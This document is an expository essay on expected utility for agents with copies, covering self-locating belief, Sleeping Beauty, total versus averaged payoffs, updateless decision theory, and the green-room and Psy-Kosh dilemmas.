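# Expected utility for agents with copies: whom to count and how to average

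## Copies, self-location and the ways of averaging their payoffs

In decision theory, the expected utility of an act is a weighted average of how well things may turn out if the agent performs it. Every possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good the agent finds it. One multiplies each utility by the probability of its outcome, adds the products, and picks the act with the largest sum. A ticket that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing, is worth five dollars to someone for whom each dollar matters as much as the last. (All the bets below rest on that assumption about money, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

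The recipe for expected utility assumes that one particular person will receive the payoff. This assumption fails in thought experiments about duplication and amnesia. Suppose a machine scanned you overnight and, depending on a coin toss, may have built a copy of you, a second person with your memories, evidence and way of deciding, in a room just like yours. If the copy exists, neither of you can tell which one you are, and you both make the same decision. Now someone offers a bet, which two people win or lose if the copy exists and only one does otherwise. The expected utility of accepting is undefined until we specify whose payoffs to count and how to combine them. Philosophers and others have done both in several ways, and the resulting numbers favour different bets.

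### Beliefs about who one is

A copy may know everything about the machine, the rooms and the coin and still not know which of two people she is. Philosophers call beliefs about this self-locating, meaning that they concern who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) takes from the philosopher John Perry, involves a shopper who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack. He believes all along that this customer is making a mess, but he doesn't believe that *he* is making it until he looks into his own cart. In David Lewis's purer example, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god sits on the tallest mountain throwing manna and the other on the coldest throwing thunderbolts, but neither knows which god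 he is.

Lewis's remedy was to spread credence, or degree of belief, over centered worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked "you are here". He thought decision theory would change very little, with probabilities and utilities attaching to centered worlds instead of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too quick, mainly because the usual rule for revising beliefs never allows an agent to give up a certainty, yet someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon must give up that certainty by noon. Copies raise a problem even before beliefs are revised, since we must decide how much credence each center should get initially, and worlds with more copies have more centers.

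### Sleeping Beauty and her duplicate

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought this difficulty to philosophers' attention with a story he credits to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, on Monday. After tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each time they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. She knows the whole arrangement. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017) counted about a hundred articles on this question, though it looks like an exercise in conditional probability.

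Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty already knew the coin was fair and that she would wake, so waking gives her no new information and no reason to change her credence.

Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3. Elga's argument compares three situations Beauty might be in: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell whether it was Monday or Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers need the result only to decide what to do on Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence that a fair coin about to be tossed will land heads should be 1/2, so the two Monday situations also deserve equal credence. All three situations therefore deserve a credence of 1/3.

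Both positions have awkward consequences. The thirder lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has learned no new fact about the world since Sunday and could predict the change. The halfer who splits her tails credence evenly between the two days gives 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to Monday after tails, so when she hears that it is Monday, she raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Long-run frequencies do not settle the question. In a thousand runs, about 500 wakings follow heads and about 1,000 follow tails, so heads is right at a third of the wakings and in half of the runs. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that the answer depends on whether one counts wakings or runs.

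The duplicating variant replaces the second day with a second body. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) puts Beauty in one of two laboratories; if the coin lands tails, the experimenters make a copy of her and put the copy in the other. A visitor, Prince Probability, knows this protocol and opens one of the doors. He is certain to find a Beauty after tails but has only a one-half chance of finding one after heads, so if he finds one, he should give heads a credence of 1/3. Halfers and thirders disagree, more or less, about whether Beauty may treat her own presence in the room as though she too had opened a door and found somebody. In another version, the incubator, Beauty does not exist beforehand, and the coin determines whether a machine creates one person or two.

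Two general rules lie behind the two answers, both named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong states them in the form now usual:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): give each possible world its ordinary probability, and within a world reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class there. In Sleeping Beauty this gives heads 1/2.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA): reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers, in any possible world, who might be you, with each counting in proportion to the probability of her world. Worlds gain credence in proportion to how many such observers they contain, and heads gets 1/3.

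(Bostrom himself used "self-indication assumption" for the extra weight on populous worlds alone, and Armstrong's SIA combines that with SSA. Another name for it is generalised thirding.)

In the statement of SSA, "reference class" means the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from, and the choice of that class can matter a great deal. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom considers the widest class, all intelligent observers who will ever have lived. He imagines Adam and Eve deciding whether to risk having a child, which would lead to a species of billions. They would then be the first two of those billions, which is extremely unlikely under SSA with that class, so Eve should put the chance of pregnancy below one in a billion, whatever she knows about human reproduction. Decisions require a second sense of "reference class", the set of agents whose payoffs enter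 the expected utility of an act. From here on, the term has this second sense unless otherwise noted.

### One bet, two verdicts

Beauty needs more than a credence to decide what to do. Once she can bet more than once, she must also decide how to regard the gains and losses of her other copies, as *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) points out. This is easier to see in a bet with a larger imbalance than Sleeping Beauty's.

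An event happens with probability 1/4. If it happens, a machine makes eight clones of you; if not, it makes none. You and any clones wake in identical rooms, not knowing whether the event happened. Each person must choose between receiving a dollar if it happened and receiving a dollar if it did not. Everyone reasons the same way and so makes the same choice.

If everyone chooses the dollar that is paid if the event happens, nine people receive a dollar each with probability 1/4, so the expected total payout is $2.25. If everyone chooses the dollar that is paid if it doesn't happen, one person receives a dollar with probability 3/4, so the expected total is $0.75. Anyone who adds up the copies' payoffs should therefore bet on the event.

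We can also average the payoffs within each world. If the event happens and everyone has bet on it, each of the nine gets a dollar, so the mean payoff is one dollar, the same as for a lone winner. Betting on the event is then worth 1/4 of a dollar and betting against it 3/4, so anyone who averages this way should bet against it.

Both calculations count the same people, nine if the event happens and one if it does not. They differ only in how they combine those people's dollars. A full account of expected utility for agents with copies therefore has to specify both whom to count and how to combine their payoffs.

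### The three aggregates

Let $p(w)$ be the probability of world $w$ before anyone reasons about her own place in it. Let $R(w,a)$ be the set of agents counted in world $w$ if the copies choose act $a$, let $n(w,a)$ be their number, and let $u_i(w,a)$ be the payoff to agent $i$. Because copies decide alike, if one chooses $a$, they all do.

The **total** adds the payoffs in each world and weights the sum by the probability of the world:

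$$T(a)=\sum_w p(w)\sum_{i\in R(w,a)}u_i(w,a)$$

The **world average** divides by the number of people before weighting:

$$W(a)=\sum_w p(w)\,\frac{1}{n(w,a)}\sum_{i\in R(w,a)}u_i(w,a)$$

The **pooled average** puts the people of all the worlds into one pool and divides once, at the end, by the number one expects to find there:

$$Q(a)=\frac{T(a)}{N(a)},\qquad N(a)=\sum_w p(w)\,n(w,a)$$

In the clone bet the expected number of people is 9/4 + 3/4 = 3, which gives these values in dollars:

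| Aggregate | Bet on the event | Bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Pooled average | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| World average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two averages are what SIA and SSA yield when each copy cares only about the money that reaches her own pocket. Lewis's recipe is then to multiply each $u_i(w,a)$ by the credence that one is agent $i$ in world $w$, and add. Under SIA every possible agent gets credence in proportion to the probability of her world. These weights have to sum to one, so the credence is $p(w)/N(a)$, and

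$$\sum_w\sum_{i\in R(w,a)}\frac{p(w)}{N(a)}\,u_i(w,a)=\frac{T(a)}{N(a)}=Q(a).$$

Under SSA, with the same agents as the class one samples from, a world keeps its probability and its inhabitants share it equally. The credence is $p(w)/n(w,a)$, and the same sum comes out as $W(a)$. In the clone bet SIA puts the probability of the event at 3/4 and SSA puts it at 1/4, which are the values of betting on it in the last two rows of the table. (Every world must contain at least one counted agent. Where a world contains none, the world average calls for dividing by zero, and one needs a further convention.)

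The act $a$ appears in these credences because a choice may affect how many agents there are. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) formalises this dependence by defining a theory of self-locating belief as a function that takes a decision problem and the agent's policy and returns a probability distribution. The agent's utilities do not affect that distribution.

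The weights in the total $T(a)$ add up to $N(a)$ rather than one, so the total is not an expectation over centered worlds. Often this makes no difference to the decision. If $N(a)$ has the same value $N$ for every available act, then $Q(a)=T(a)/N$. Since $N$ is positive, $Q$ and $T$ rank the acts in the same order.

So the total and the pooled average rank acts the same way whenever the expected number of agents counted does not depend on the act, but their rankings can differ when it does. If one act leaves one person with $10 and another leaves three people with $5 each, the total is higher under the second act ($15 against $10), while the pooled average is higher under the first ($10 against $5). The two pooled averages are taken over different populations.

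If an act leads to the same number of counted agents in every world, then $n(w,a)=N(a)$ throughout and the world average $W(a)$ equals $Q(a)$. The clone bet fails this condition on worlds, because one world has nine people and the other has one. It does meet the condition on acts, because the expected number of people is three whatever they choose. The world average therefore differs from the other two aggregates in the table. When the number of agents is the same in every world and under every act, all three aggregates rank acts alike, so someone without copies never has to choose among them.

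An agent who bets like a thirder need not have a thirder's credences. Suppose a copy uses SSA, and so gives the event credence 1/4, but reasons that if she takes the bet then all nine copies do, and adds up their winnings. She gets 9/4 against 3/4, the totals in the table. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist with SSA credences generally acts as a causal decision theorist with SIA credences does. Evidential decision theorists weigh an act by what it would be evidence for, including what one's copies do, while causal decision theorists weigh only what the act brings about.

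Using SIA credences and also adding up everyone's winnings counts the copies twice. Suppose the prize for betting against the event can vary. An agent that counts the copies only once, by adding up their winnings, should be indifferent between the bets when that prize is three dollars. An agent that counts them twice compares 3/4 × 9 with 1/4 of the prize, so it is indifferent only when the prize is 27 dollars.

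All three formulas give equal weight to the people within one world, which is another choice. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), an experimenter randomly assigns the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to five copies and feeds them in proportion, so that they wake with very different bodies. Each must bet on her own number before she can notice her size. If they aim to maximize the sum of their winnings, they should treat all five positions as equally likely and bet on 1, since two of them have that number. If they instead weight each person's winnings by her body mass, and the heaviest weighs more than twice as much as each of the two lightest, they should all bet on 10, as though their credences were proportional to body mass. The copies' evidence doesn't rule out this second aim, though nobody is likely to adopt it.

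### The 1997 exchange

Three years before Elga's paper, much of this had come up on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. In September 1997, Wei Dai posted *copying related probability question* (Dai 1997), which describes an experiment in which heads produces a duplicate and tails does not (the reverse of the usual Sleeping Beauty convention). Dai asked for the probability that you are a clone, the probability that the coin landed heads, and the probability that it landed heads once you have learned that you are not a clone. Dai saw two defensible sets of answers. The first, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3, matches what was later called SSA, and the second, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2, matches what was later called SIA.

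In *Re: copying related probability question*, Hal Finney (1997) used frequencies, imagining that the experiment was repeated on everyone who came out of it. He drew the family tree for six tosses that alternate between heads and tails, then calculated what share of each kind of outcome each of the eight resulting people would remember. The shares averaged 1/4, 1/2 and 49/160 across the eight people, close to the halfer's set. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), replying under the same title, reached the halfer's set directly, arguing that the subject has received no information about the coin.

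Dai preferred the other set, and objected that Finney's frequencies would change radically if the experimenter killed each clone at the end of a run, though the probabilities during the run should not. Dai's own derivation starts from the third question. Someone who knows that she is the original should answer 1/2, just as she would if heads had only caused a glass of water to be boiled somewhere. Someone who knows only that the coin landed heads is as likely to be the clone as the original. So three possibilities are equally likely (original after tails, original after heads, clone after heads), as Elga would later argue.

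Dai then argued that a subject who answers the third question with probability $a_3$ should be willing, after learning that he is the original, to lose $1/a_3$ dollars if the coin landed heads and win $1/(1-a_3)$ dollars if it landed tails. For a halfer, with $a_3$ = 1/3, that means risking 3 dollars to win 1.50 on the toss of a fair coin, so the experimenter makes 75 cents a run on average.

Finney replied that the subject might be right to accept. He suggested that when cloning is involved, one could judge a bet on a "per instance" basis. Suppose the original bets 200 dollars against the experimenter's 100 that the coin landed tails. If it did, he wins 100 and has not been cloned. If it landed heads, he loses 200, but there are now two of him, so the loss is 100 per person and the bet is even. Finney justified dividing the loss by arguing that cloning splits a person's property in two but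 also doubles his capacity to earn, so the pair can carry twice the liability.

Finney's rule is the world average, with both the original and the clone in the reference class. The bet is worth 0 under this rule, −50 under the total and about −33 under the pooled average. But only the original bets, and only the original has been told that he is not a clone. If we count only people who have been told this, there is exactly one in each world, so all three aggregates are −50. Finney's rule makes the bet even only because it both averages within worlds and counts the clone, who does not bet.

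Finney was defending Yudkowsky's answer of 1/3, but Yudkowsky did not accept the defence. A subject who knows he is the original should bet at even odds, because the experimenter makes one bet with one person however the coin falls. For a subject who has not been told, Yudkowsky worked out the odds from the experimenter's side. Risking 200 dollars to win 100 on heads breaks even, because two people win 100 each on heads and one person loses 200 on tails. This calculation adds up the payoffs of everyone who bets, and it gives the thirder's odds. Yudkowsky was uneasy with the result because he could not see what information the subject had gained.

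The reference class was disputed from the start. Dai thought that in copying cases it was clearly the class of your potential clones. Bostrom (1997) later objected that the actual world also contains people unconnected with the experiment, and that they make a difference. He used the philosopher John Leslie's example of a coin toss that creates either ten people or one. If nobody else exists, he held, finding yourself alive should not make the larger group much more likely, and he called SIA, the axiom that implies otherwise, dubious. If there are also a thousand outsiders, learning that the toss created you favours the larger group by nearly ten to one, because the people it created make up about 1 percent of everyone in one case and 0.1 percent in the other. Dai answered that you never have any chance of being an outsider, so the number of outsiders cannot matter, and the odds are exactly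 ten to one with or without them. His argument relies on SIA, however, which Bostrom doubted.

Bostrom also objected to the per-instance rule. A clone need not think a loss half as bad because another clone bears half of it; he might regard the other clone as a further part of himself and count the whole 200 dollars as lost. Bostrom treated how copies value each other's money as a separate matter from the cloning. Ten years later, Finney made a similar distinction. In Finney and Dai (2007), *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he compared an outcome with 91 people in it to an outcome with one, and found it compelling to believe that one is in the larger group. But he suggested that one might still want to ignore that probability when choosing, and decide based on how one's survivors would fare.

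## The view that the population is fixed before anyone is copied

Some years after the 1997 exchange, Dai proposed an approach he called updateless decision theory. A copy who follows it asks which plan would have been best before the copying, counting everyone who might result, and carries out her part of that plan. She does not first work out which copy she probably is. Even after she learns that she belongs to one group of copies, she still counts the members of the other groups.

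The more familiar method is to update one's probabilities on everything one knows when acting, then pick the act with the highest expected utility. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* favours this method and calls what it maximises ex interim expected utility. An updateless agent instead maximises ex ante expected utility by comparing whole policies using the probabilities she started with.

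### The formula

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every situation in which the agent may have to choose. A situation here means everything she then perceives and remembers, so copies who cannot tell themselves apart are in the same situation and receive the same instruction. Let $o(w,\pi)$ be the outcome in world $w$ if the agent follows $\pi$ throughout, and let $u$ be the utility of an outcome. The value of the policy is

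$$U(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\,u\big(o(w,\pi)\big)$$

and updateless choice means following the policy with the highest value. The probabilities $p(w)$ are the original ones, and the agent never replaces them with revised ones. Nor does the formula contain a probability of being one copy rather than another.

An updateless agent can still use what she learns. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is a policy, and it is better than always taking one or never taking one. In ordinary decisions, she chooses the same acts as an agent who updates. If what she does when it rains affects only the worlds in which it rains, the best instruction for rain is the one that does best in those worlds, which is also what an agent who has updated on the rain would choose. The two agents may choose differently when a choice also affects worlds in which the agent never faces it, or when different numbers of people face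 it in different worlds.

The formula evaluates each outcome as a whole, so with copies one must still decide how to calculate $u$ from their separate payoffs. In the clone bet, someone who uses the total bets on the event, while someone who uses the world average bets against it. Both are updateless and count everyone who might result, so evaluating the bet from before the copying settles whom to count but not how to average their payoffs.

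### The argument from precommitment

Suppose a machine will copy you tonight. Tomorrow one of the two resulting people, whom the machine picks at random, will find a button in her room. If she presses it, she loses ten dollars and the other copy gains a million.

Tonight you would want whichever successor finds the button to press it, and you would sign a contract forcing her to. You have no reason to favour either successor, and pressing makes them $999,990 better off in total, or $499,995 each on average. But if you wake up next to the button with no contract and care only about your own money, pressing costs you $10 and gains you nothing.

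The two figures are consistent because tonight's calculation covers two people and tomorrow's covers one. Tonight's $499,995 is the mean of a ten-dollar loss and a million-dollar gain. Defenders of updateless choice point out that nothing happened overnight to show that the plan was bad, since you already knew that one of you would find the button. They argue that if you would have paid a lawyer to bind you to the plan, a good decision theory should get you to follow it without the lawyer.

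*Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment due to Vladimir Nesov, applies the same reasoning to a single person. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while refusing had an expected value of zero, so updateless agents pay.

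A commenter on *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* removed the predictor by using two people who don't care about each other. A coin picks one of them, who may give up $100, and if he does, the other receives $10,000. Before the toss, each would gain by agreeing to pay if picked. After the toss, the one picked gains nothing by keeping his word. This is an ordinary commitment problem, of the kind people solve with contracts and reputations.

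The argument shows that it would be useful to be bound in advance, but not that someone who isn't bound should act as if he were. An earlier self's preferences do not always have authority over a later self. If two copies play chess for a prize, each can reasonably try to win, even though their original had no reason to favor either. Someone who accepts the updateless verdict about the button therefore has to hold that a copy should keep valuing the other copy's money as the original did, or at least act as if she does.

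### The green-room dilemma

Yudkowsky meant his 2009 dilemma to show that updating can leave even a copy who values the others worse off. The coin is a binary digit of pi that you have never looked up, so nobody can treat both results as real in different branches of a quantum universe. If the digit is 1 (heads), you will become 20 copies, with 18 waking in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is 0 (tails), 2 will wake in green rooms and 18 in red.

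The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He makes these transfers only if they all agree. They will all give the same answer because they are copies in the same situation.

| Coin | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Sum if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 gain $1 each | 2 lose $3 each | +$12 |
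| Tails | 2 gain $1 each | 18 lose $3 each | −$52 |

Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes has an expected total of (12 − 52)/2 = −20 dollars. Saying no is worth zero, so you want your copies to say no.

Now you wake up in a green room. On heads, 18 of the 20 copies see green, and on tails only 2 do, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 9/10. You care about all twenty copies, so you recalculate the expected sum: 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +5.6 dollars. You and everyone else in a green room say yes, so the group accepts, although you had wanted it to refuse.

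The disagreement between halfers and thirders doesn't matter here, because both worlds contain twenty copies. SIA and SSA therefore both give 9/10, provided that SSA's class of observers includes all twenty. If the class includes only the copies who see green, the credence stays at 1/2, since both worlds contain such copies. The second calculation then gives −20 and no longer conflicts with the first.

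Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on evidence of this kind, because before the experiment it would judge that updating leads to a loss. The general question is when an agent would choose to keep its own decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on this question for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless kinds.

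But Yudkowsky was uneasy about giving up such updates. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations may produce Boltzmann brains, which briefly have all your experiences, along with false memories, and these might greatly outnumber ordinary observers. If you may not reason from the fact that you find yourself in one place rather than another, it is hard to see how you could conclude that you are not a Boltzmann brain. An updateless agent can decide how to act without settling whether it is one. It treats its choice as the choice of every brain in that situation, and nearly all the value at stake lies with the ordinary observers, since a brain that is about to dissolve can accomplish very little.

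### Copies who care only about their own money

The dilemma looks different if each copy cares only about her own money. Before the experiment, saying yes is worth −20/20, or minus one dollar, per copy. After a copy sees green, saying yes is worth plus one dollar to her.

A copy in a green room gains a dollar whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the new figure is +1 even if she gives heads a credence of 9/10, 1/2 or anything else. It differs from the −1 because it averages over only the copies in green rooms, while the −1 averages over all twenty. Copies in red rooms lose three dollars each, and a copy has an even chance of either colour, so the overall average is the mean of +1 and −3, which is −1.

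For selfish copies, then, the two figures do not contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions, and one has to decide which question matters. A holder of the ex ante view keeps the people in red rooms in the calculation because they were in it when the policy was chosen. People treat insurance in much the same way. After a year without a fire, you would be richer if you had not paid the premium, but few people conclude that buying the insurance was a mistake.

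### Copies who share one goal

The copies in Yudkowsky's own example care about all twenty people, and their second calculation still includes the losses in the red rooms, so the +5.6 needs a different explanation. He says he first suspected that he had counted the gains of a varying number of friends in green rooms more than once, and he tested this by removing the friends from the example.

In the new version, all the copies want as many paperclips as possible and care about nothing else. If everyone in a green room says yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. If they disagree, he destroys five. Before the experiment, the expected value of a yes is (1 − 3)/2 = −1 paperclip. After a copy sees green, it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The conflict remains, although no copy has a payoff of her own that anyone could leave out.

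The number of copies making the decision does vary. After heads, 18 of them jointly produce one paperclip, and each credits herself with the whole of it. After tails, only two are jointly responsible for destroying three. A credence of 9/10 already reflects how many deciders there are in each world, so giving every decider full credit for the joint result counts them twice, as in the clone bet, and gives the heads world too much weight.

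Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies divide responsibility. With the original dollar payoffs, a copy in a green room would count 1/18 of the gain after heads and 1/2 of the loss after tails:

$$0.9\times\frac{12}{18}-0.1\times\frac{52}{2}=0.6-2.6=-2$$

She says no, as the plan required. For the paperclips the figure is 0.9/18 − 0.3/2 = −0.1.

These figures are the ex ante values, −20 and −1, divided by ten, which is the expected number of deciders. To see why, let $d(w)$ be the number of deciders in world $w$ and $D=\sum_w p(w)d(w)$ their expected number, and let $G(w,a)$ be the joint result if they all choose $a$. A decider's credence in world $w$ is $p(w)d(w)/D$. If she takes a share $1/d(w)$ of the result, the number of deciders cancels:

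$$\sum_w\frac{p(w)\,d(w)}{D}\cdot\frac{G(w,a)}{d(w)}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_w p(w)\,G(w,a)$$

As long as $D$ is the same for every act, this ranks the acts just as the ex ante calculation does.

In the actual game, all the copies in green rooms decide on the same round of payments. The figure of +5.6 would be correct if each of them triggered a separate round. There would then be 18 rounds worth $12 each after heads and 2 rounds worth −$52 each after tails. The expected total would be (216 − 104)/2 = 56 dollars, or 5.6 for each of the ten expected deciders, and the copies would be right to say yes.

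The gap can be much larger. Suppose a coin has a 1/1000 probability of landing heads. Heads puts a million copies in green rooms, while tails puts one copy in a green room and the rest in red rooms. Those in green rooms must guess how the coin landed, and a wrong guess is a catastrophe for everybody. A copy who sees green should be about 99.9 percent confident of heads. But if the copies guess heads on that basis, they avoid the catastrophe one time in a thousand, compared with 999 times in a thousand if they guess tails.

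An agent who updates can object to the division of credit. Given that she is in a green room, the expected sum if everyone there says yes is $5.60, and if the game were run a thousand times, the average over all wakings in green rooms would be close to that. Defenders of the plan can accept this and reply that the same policy gives a copy in a red room an expected sum of −$45.60 (0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 52). Each copy has an even chance of either colour, so the policy's overall expected sum is the mean of the two figures, −$20. Over the thousand games, the group would lose about $20,000.

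Splitting the credit and updateless choice agree here, but they disagree in Counterfactual Mugging. Nobody makes a decision in the world where Omega hands out the $10,000, so nobody there can take a share of the credit, and the reward is left out of the sum. An agent who splits credit therefore compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay, while an updateless agent pays. The two could be reconciled by treating Omega's prediction as a decision by a copy of you, but that is an extra assumption about how Omega predicts.

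### The same conflict without any copies

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on Yudkowsky's dilemma, replied that the problem does not depend on copying. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. A logical coin then selects one of two buckets, one with 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble in secret, and those with green marbles vote under the original payment rule. The figures are the same as before, yet anyone who draws a green marble should clearly be 90 percent confident that the bucket is mostly green.

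*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* states the puzzle in simpler terms. Ten people want to help a charity. They go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of the ten, picked at random, becomes a decider. If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each learns whether he is a decider, but nothing about the others. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

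Before anyone learns whether he is a decider, agreeing on yea has an expected value of (1,000 + 100)/2 = $550, which is less than the $700 from nay, so the group should agree on nay. Randomising doesn't help, because disagreement forfeits the whole donation. But a person who learns that he is a decider should become 90 percent confident of tails, which raises the expected value of yea to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, more than the $700 from nay.

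Commenters on the puzzle tried dividing the donation by the number of deciders. Yea then gives 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay gives 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are the original values of $550 and $700 divided by five, the expected number of deciders. One commenter noted that the rules could be changed to actually divide the money, with each decider receiving an equal part to pass on to the charity. Each person then expects to handle $55 under yea and $70 under nay before the toss, and $110 and $140 once he knows that he is a decider, so nay has the higher expected value both times.

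Because these are separate people, we can also ask what one of them should do if the others' answers are fixed. Suppose he is sure that all the others will say yea whenever they are deciders. If he is a decider, his own yea is worth $910 and his nay is worth $70, since nay earns money only when he is the sole decider. Yea is also better before the toss, when a policy of yea is worth $550 and a policy of nay is worth $130. So each way of posing the question gives the same answer before and after the toss.

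| What he compares | Yea | Nay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers alike, before the toss | 550 | 700 |
| Everyone answers alike, after he learns he is a decider, credit split | 110 | 140 |
| Others fixed at yea, before the toss | 550 | 130 |
| Others fixed at yea, after he learns he is a decider | 910 | 70 |
| Everyone answers alike, after he learns he is a decider, full credit | 910 | 700 |

Only the last row reverses an earlier verdict. It compares the $910 he expects if everyone says yea with the $700 he expects if everyone says nay, but it leaves out what the two policies yield when he is not a decider. In those cases heads is 90 percent likely, and yea yields an average of $190.

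Another comment explains how a person can be so well informed and still do badly by acting on what he knows. Once everybody knows whether he is a decider, nine of the ten people will have guessed the coin correctly, whichever way it landed. But after heads, the one person who guessed wrong is the only decider. The evidence therefore misleads deciders in half of the games, and the charity's outcome depends on that fraction.

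How the decision-maker gets the information also matters. Suppose an outsider decides for the group and may first open one door he chooses. If he finds a decider behind it, he should say yea and expect $910. If he finds someone else, he should say nay and expect $700. He has an even chance of each, so this policy is worth $805, better than always saying nay. But if a host always leads him to a door with a decider behind it, he learns nothing about the coin, because he would have seen a decider however it landed. The deciders as a group are in that second position. Every game has at least one decider, so the group learns nothing about the coin from the fact that its members are deciders.

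What follows for updating? Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, draws out Psy-Kosh's point. If the conflict were a sufficient reason not to update on a green room, it would also be a reason not to update on a green marble, and so a reason against ordinary Bayesian reasoning whenever a logical fact is uncertain. Few people would go that far. Ape in the coat first leaves the bet aside and turns to a standard test for credences, that one's present credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later. The green-room update passes. Half the time a copy sees green and moves to 0.9, and half the time she sees red and moves to 0.1, which averages out at the original 0.5. (The thirder's predictable update in Sleeping Beauty fails it.)

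So the credence of 9/10 seems to be correct, and the problem comes from how the agent uses it. This weakens Yudkowsky's first conclusion, that agents should stop updating their probabilities, but it does not weaken the case for updateless *choice*. An agent can believe that heads is 90 percent likely and still follow the policy that was best before the toss.

The version with marbles shows that the conflict can arise without copying, and it can arise even for one forgetful driver on a motorway. Copying can still matter, though. Psy-Kosh's players exist both before and after the coin toss, so the three aggregates cannot disagree as they do in the clone bet. Copies are also bound to give the same answer, while strangers with the same goal might not.

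### How far back, and for whose benefit

The main objection to the ex ante view is that it leaves its two most important inputs unspecified. The definition in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* requires only that the policy be best with respect to *some* prior, even though "before anyone is copied" suggests a definite moment. Different priors favour different policies.

Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin in Counterfactual Mugging. The digit was always fixed, even when you didn't know it. If you looked it up yesterday, you would pay under a policy chosen last week but refuse under one chosen this morning. If you have known the digit since school, you would have to choose your policy from a child's point of view, and for easier sums you might have to go back to before you could count. Choosing an early starting point also creates a practical problem. Two updateless agents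 with different initial beliefs may settle on policies that work badly together, and each may have committed in advance to ignoring what it learns about the other.

It is also unclear whose welfare should enter $u$. In the button case, counting both copies seemed natural because both are successors of one person. If the button instead always belongs to Alice, and the million would go to Bob, a stranger, then a selfish Alice never had a reason to agree to press it. We could give her one only by imagining that she chose before she knew which of the two she was. If we allow that step whenever it is convenient, we are describing impartial concern for everybody rather than self-interest.

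The choice of $u$ can even reverse the theory's characteristic advice to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. An agent might value outcomes only in worlds that contain her as the person now deciding, and treat all other worlds as equally good. The reward is in one of those other worlds, so she maximises $U(\pi)$ by refusing to pay, just as an agent who had updated would. An exchange under *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* gives a more general example, with ten coin flips that each make copies after tails and none after heads. If we can assign any utilities we like to money held by the copies in each sequence, the agent's bets can match almost any way of updating, including ways that break the rules of probability. So we cannot tell whether an agent is updateless from the fact that it bets as if it had updated.

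Defenders reply that these are inputs to the theory, not gaps in it. Ordinary expected utility theory also takes preferences and initial beliefs as given, and nobody counts that against it. If someone preferred the catastrophe in the guessing game, she should guess heads according to updateless choice, and the fault would lie with her preferences. Similarly, in *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong looks for the correct decision without first settling what the copies should believe, and the answer depends on how they value one another.

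Armstrong also offers a way to avoid some of the arbitrariness. In *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, he notes that the class of "exact copies of me" keeps changing as people learn different things, whereas the class of all decisions correlated with one's own already includes whatever one would have precommitted to. This is a good reason to let an agent's choice cover everyone who will choose alike, but it does not determine whose payoffs count. In the green-room dilemma, the copies in red rooms make no decision, and the whole conflict for selfish copies is over whether to count the red-room copies' losses.

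There is also an argument against writing the updating into $u$. This works when worlds without the agent are irrelevant to her choice. But if her choice affects whether she will exist, she needs a specific utility for not existing, and updating doesn't provide one. If she adopted these utilities only to reproduce the results of updating, it would be odd for this new number to influence what she does.

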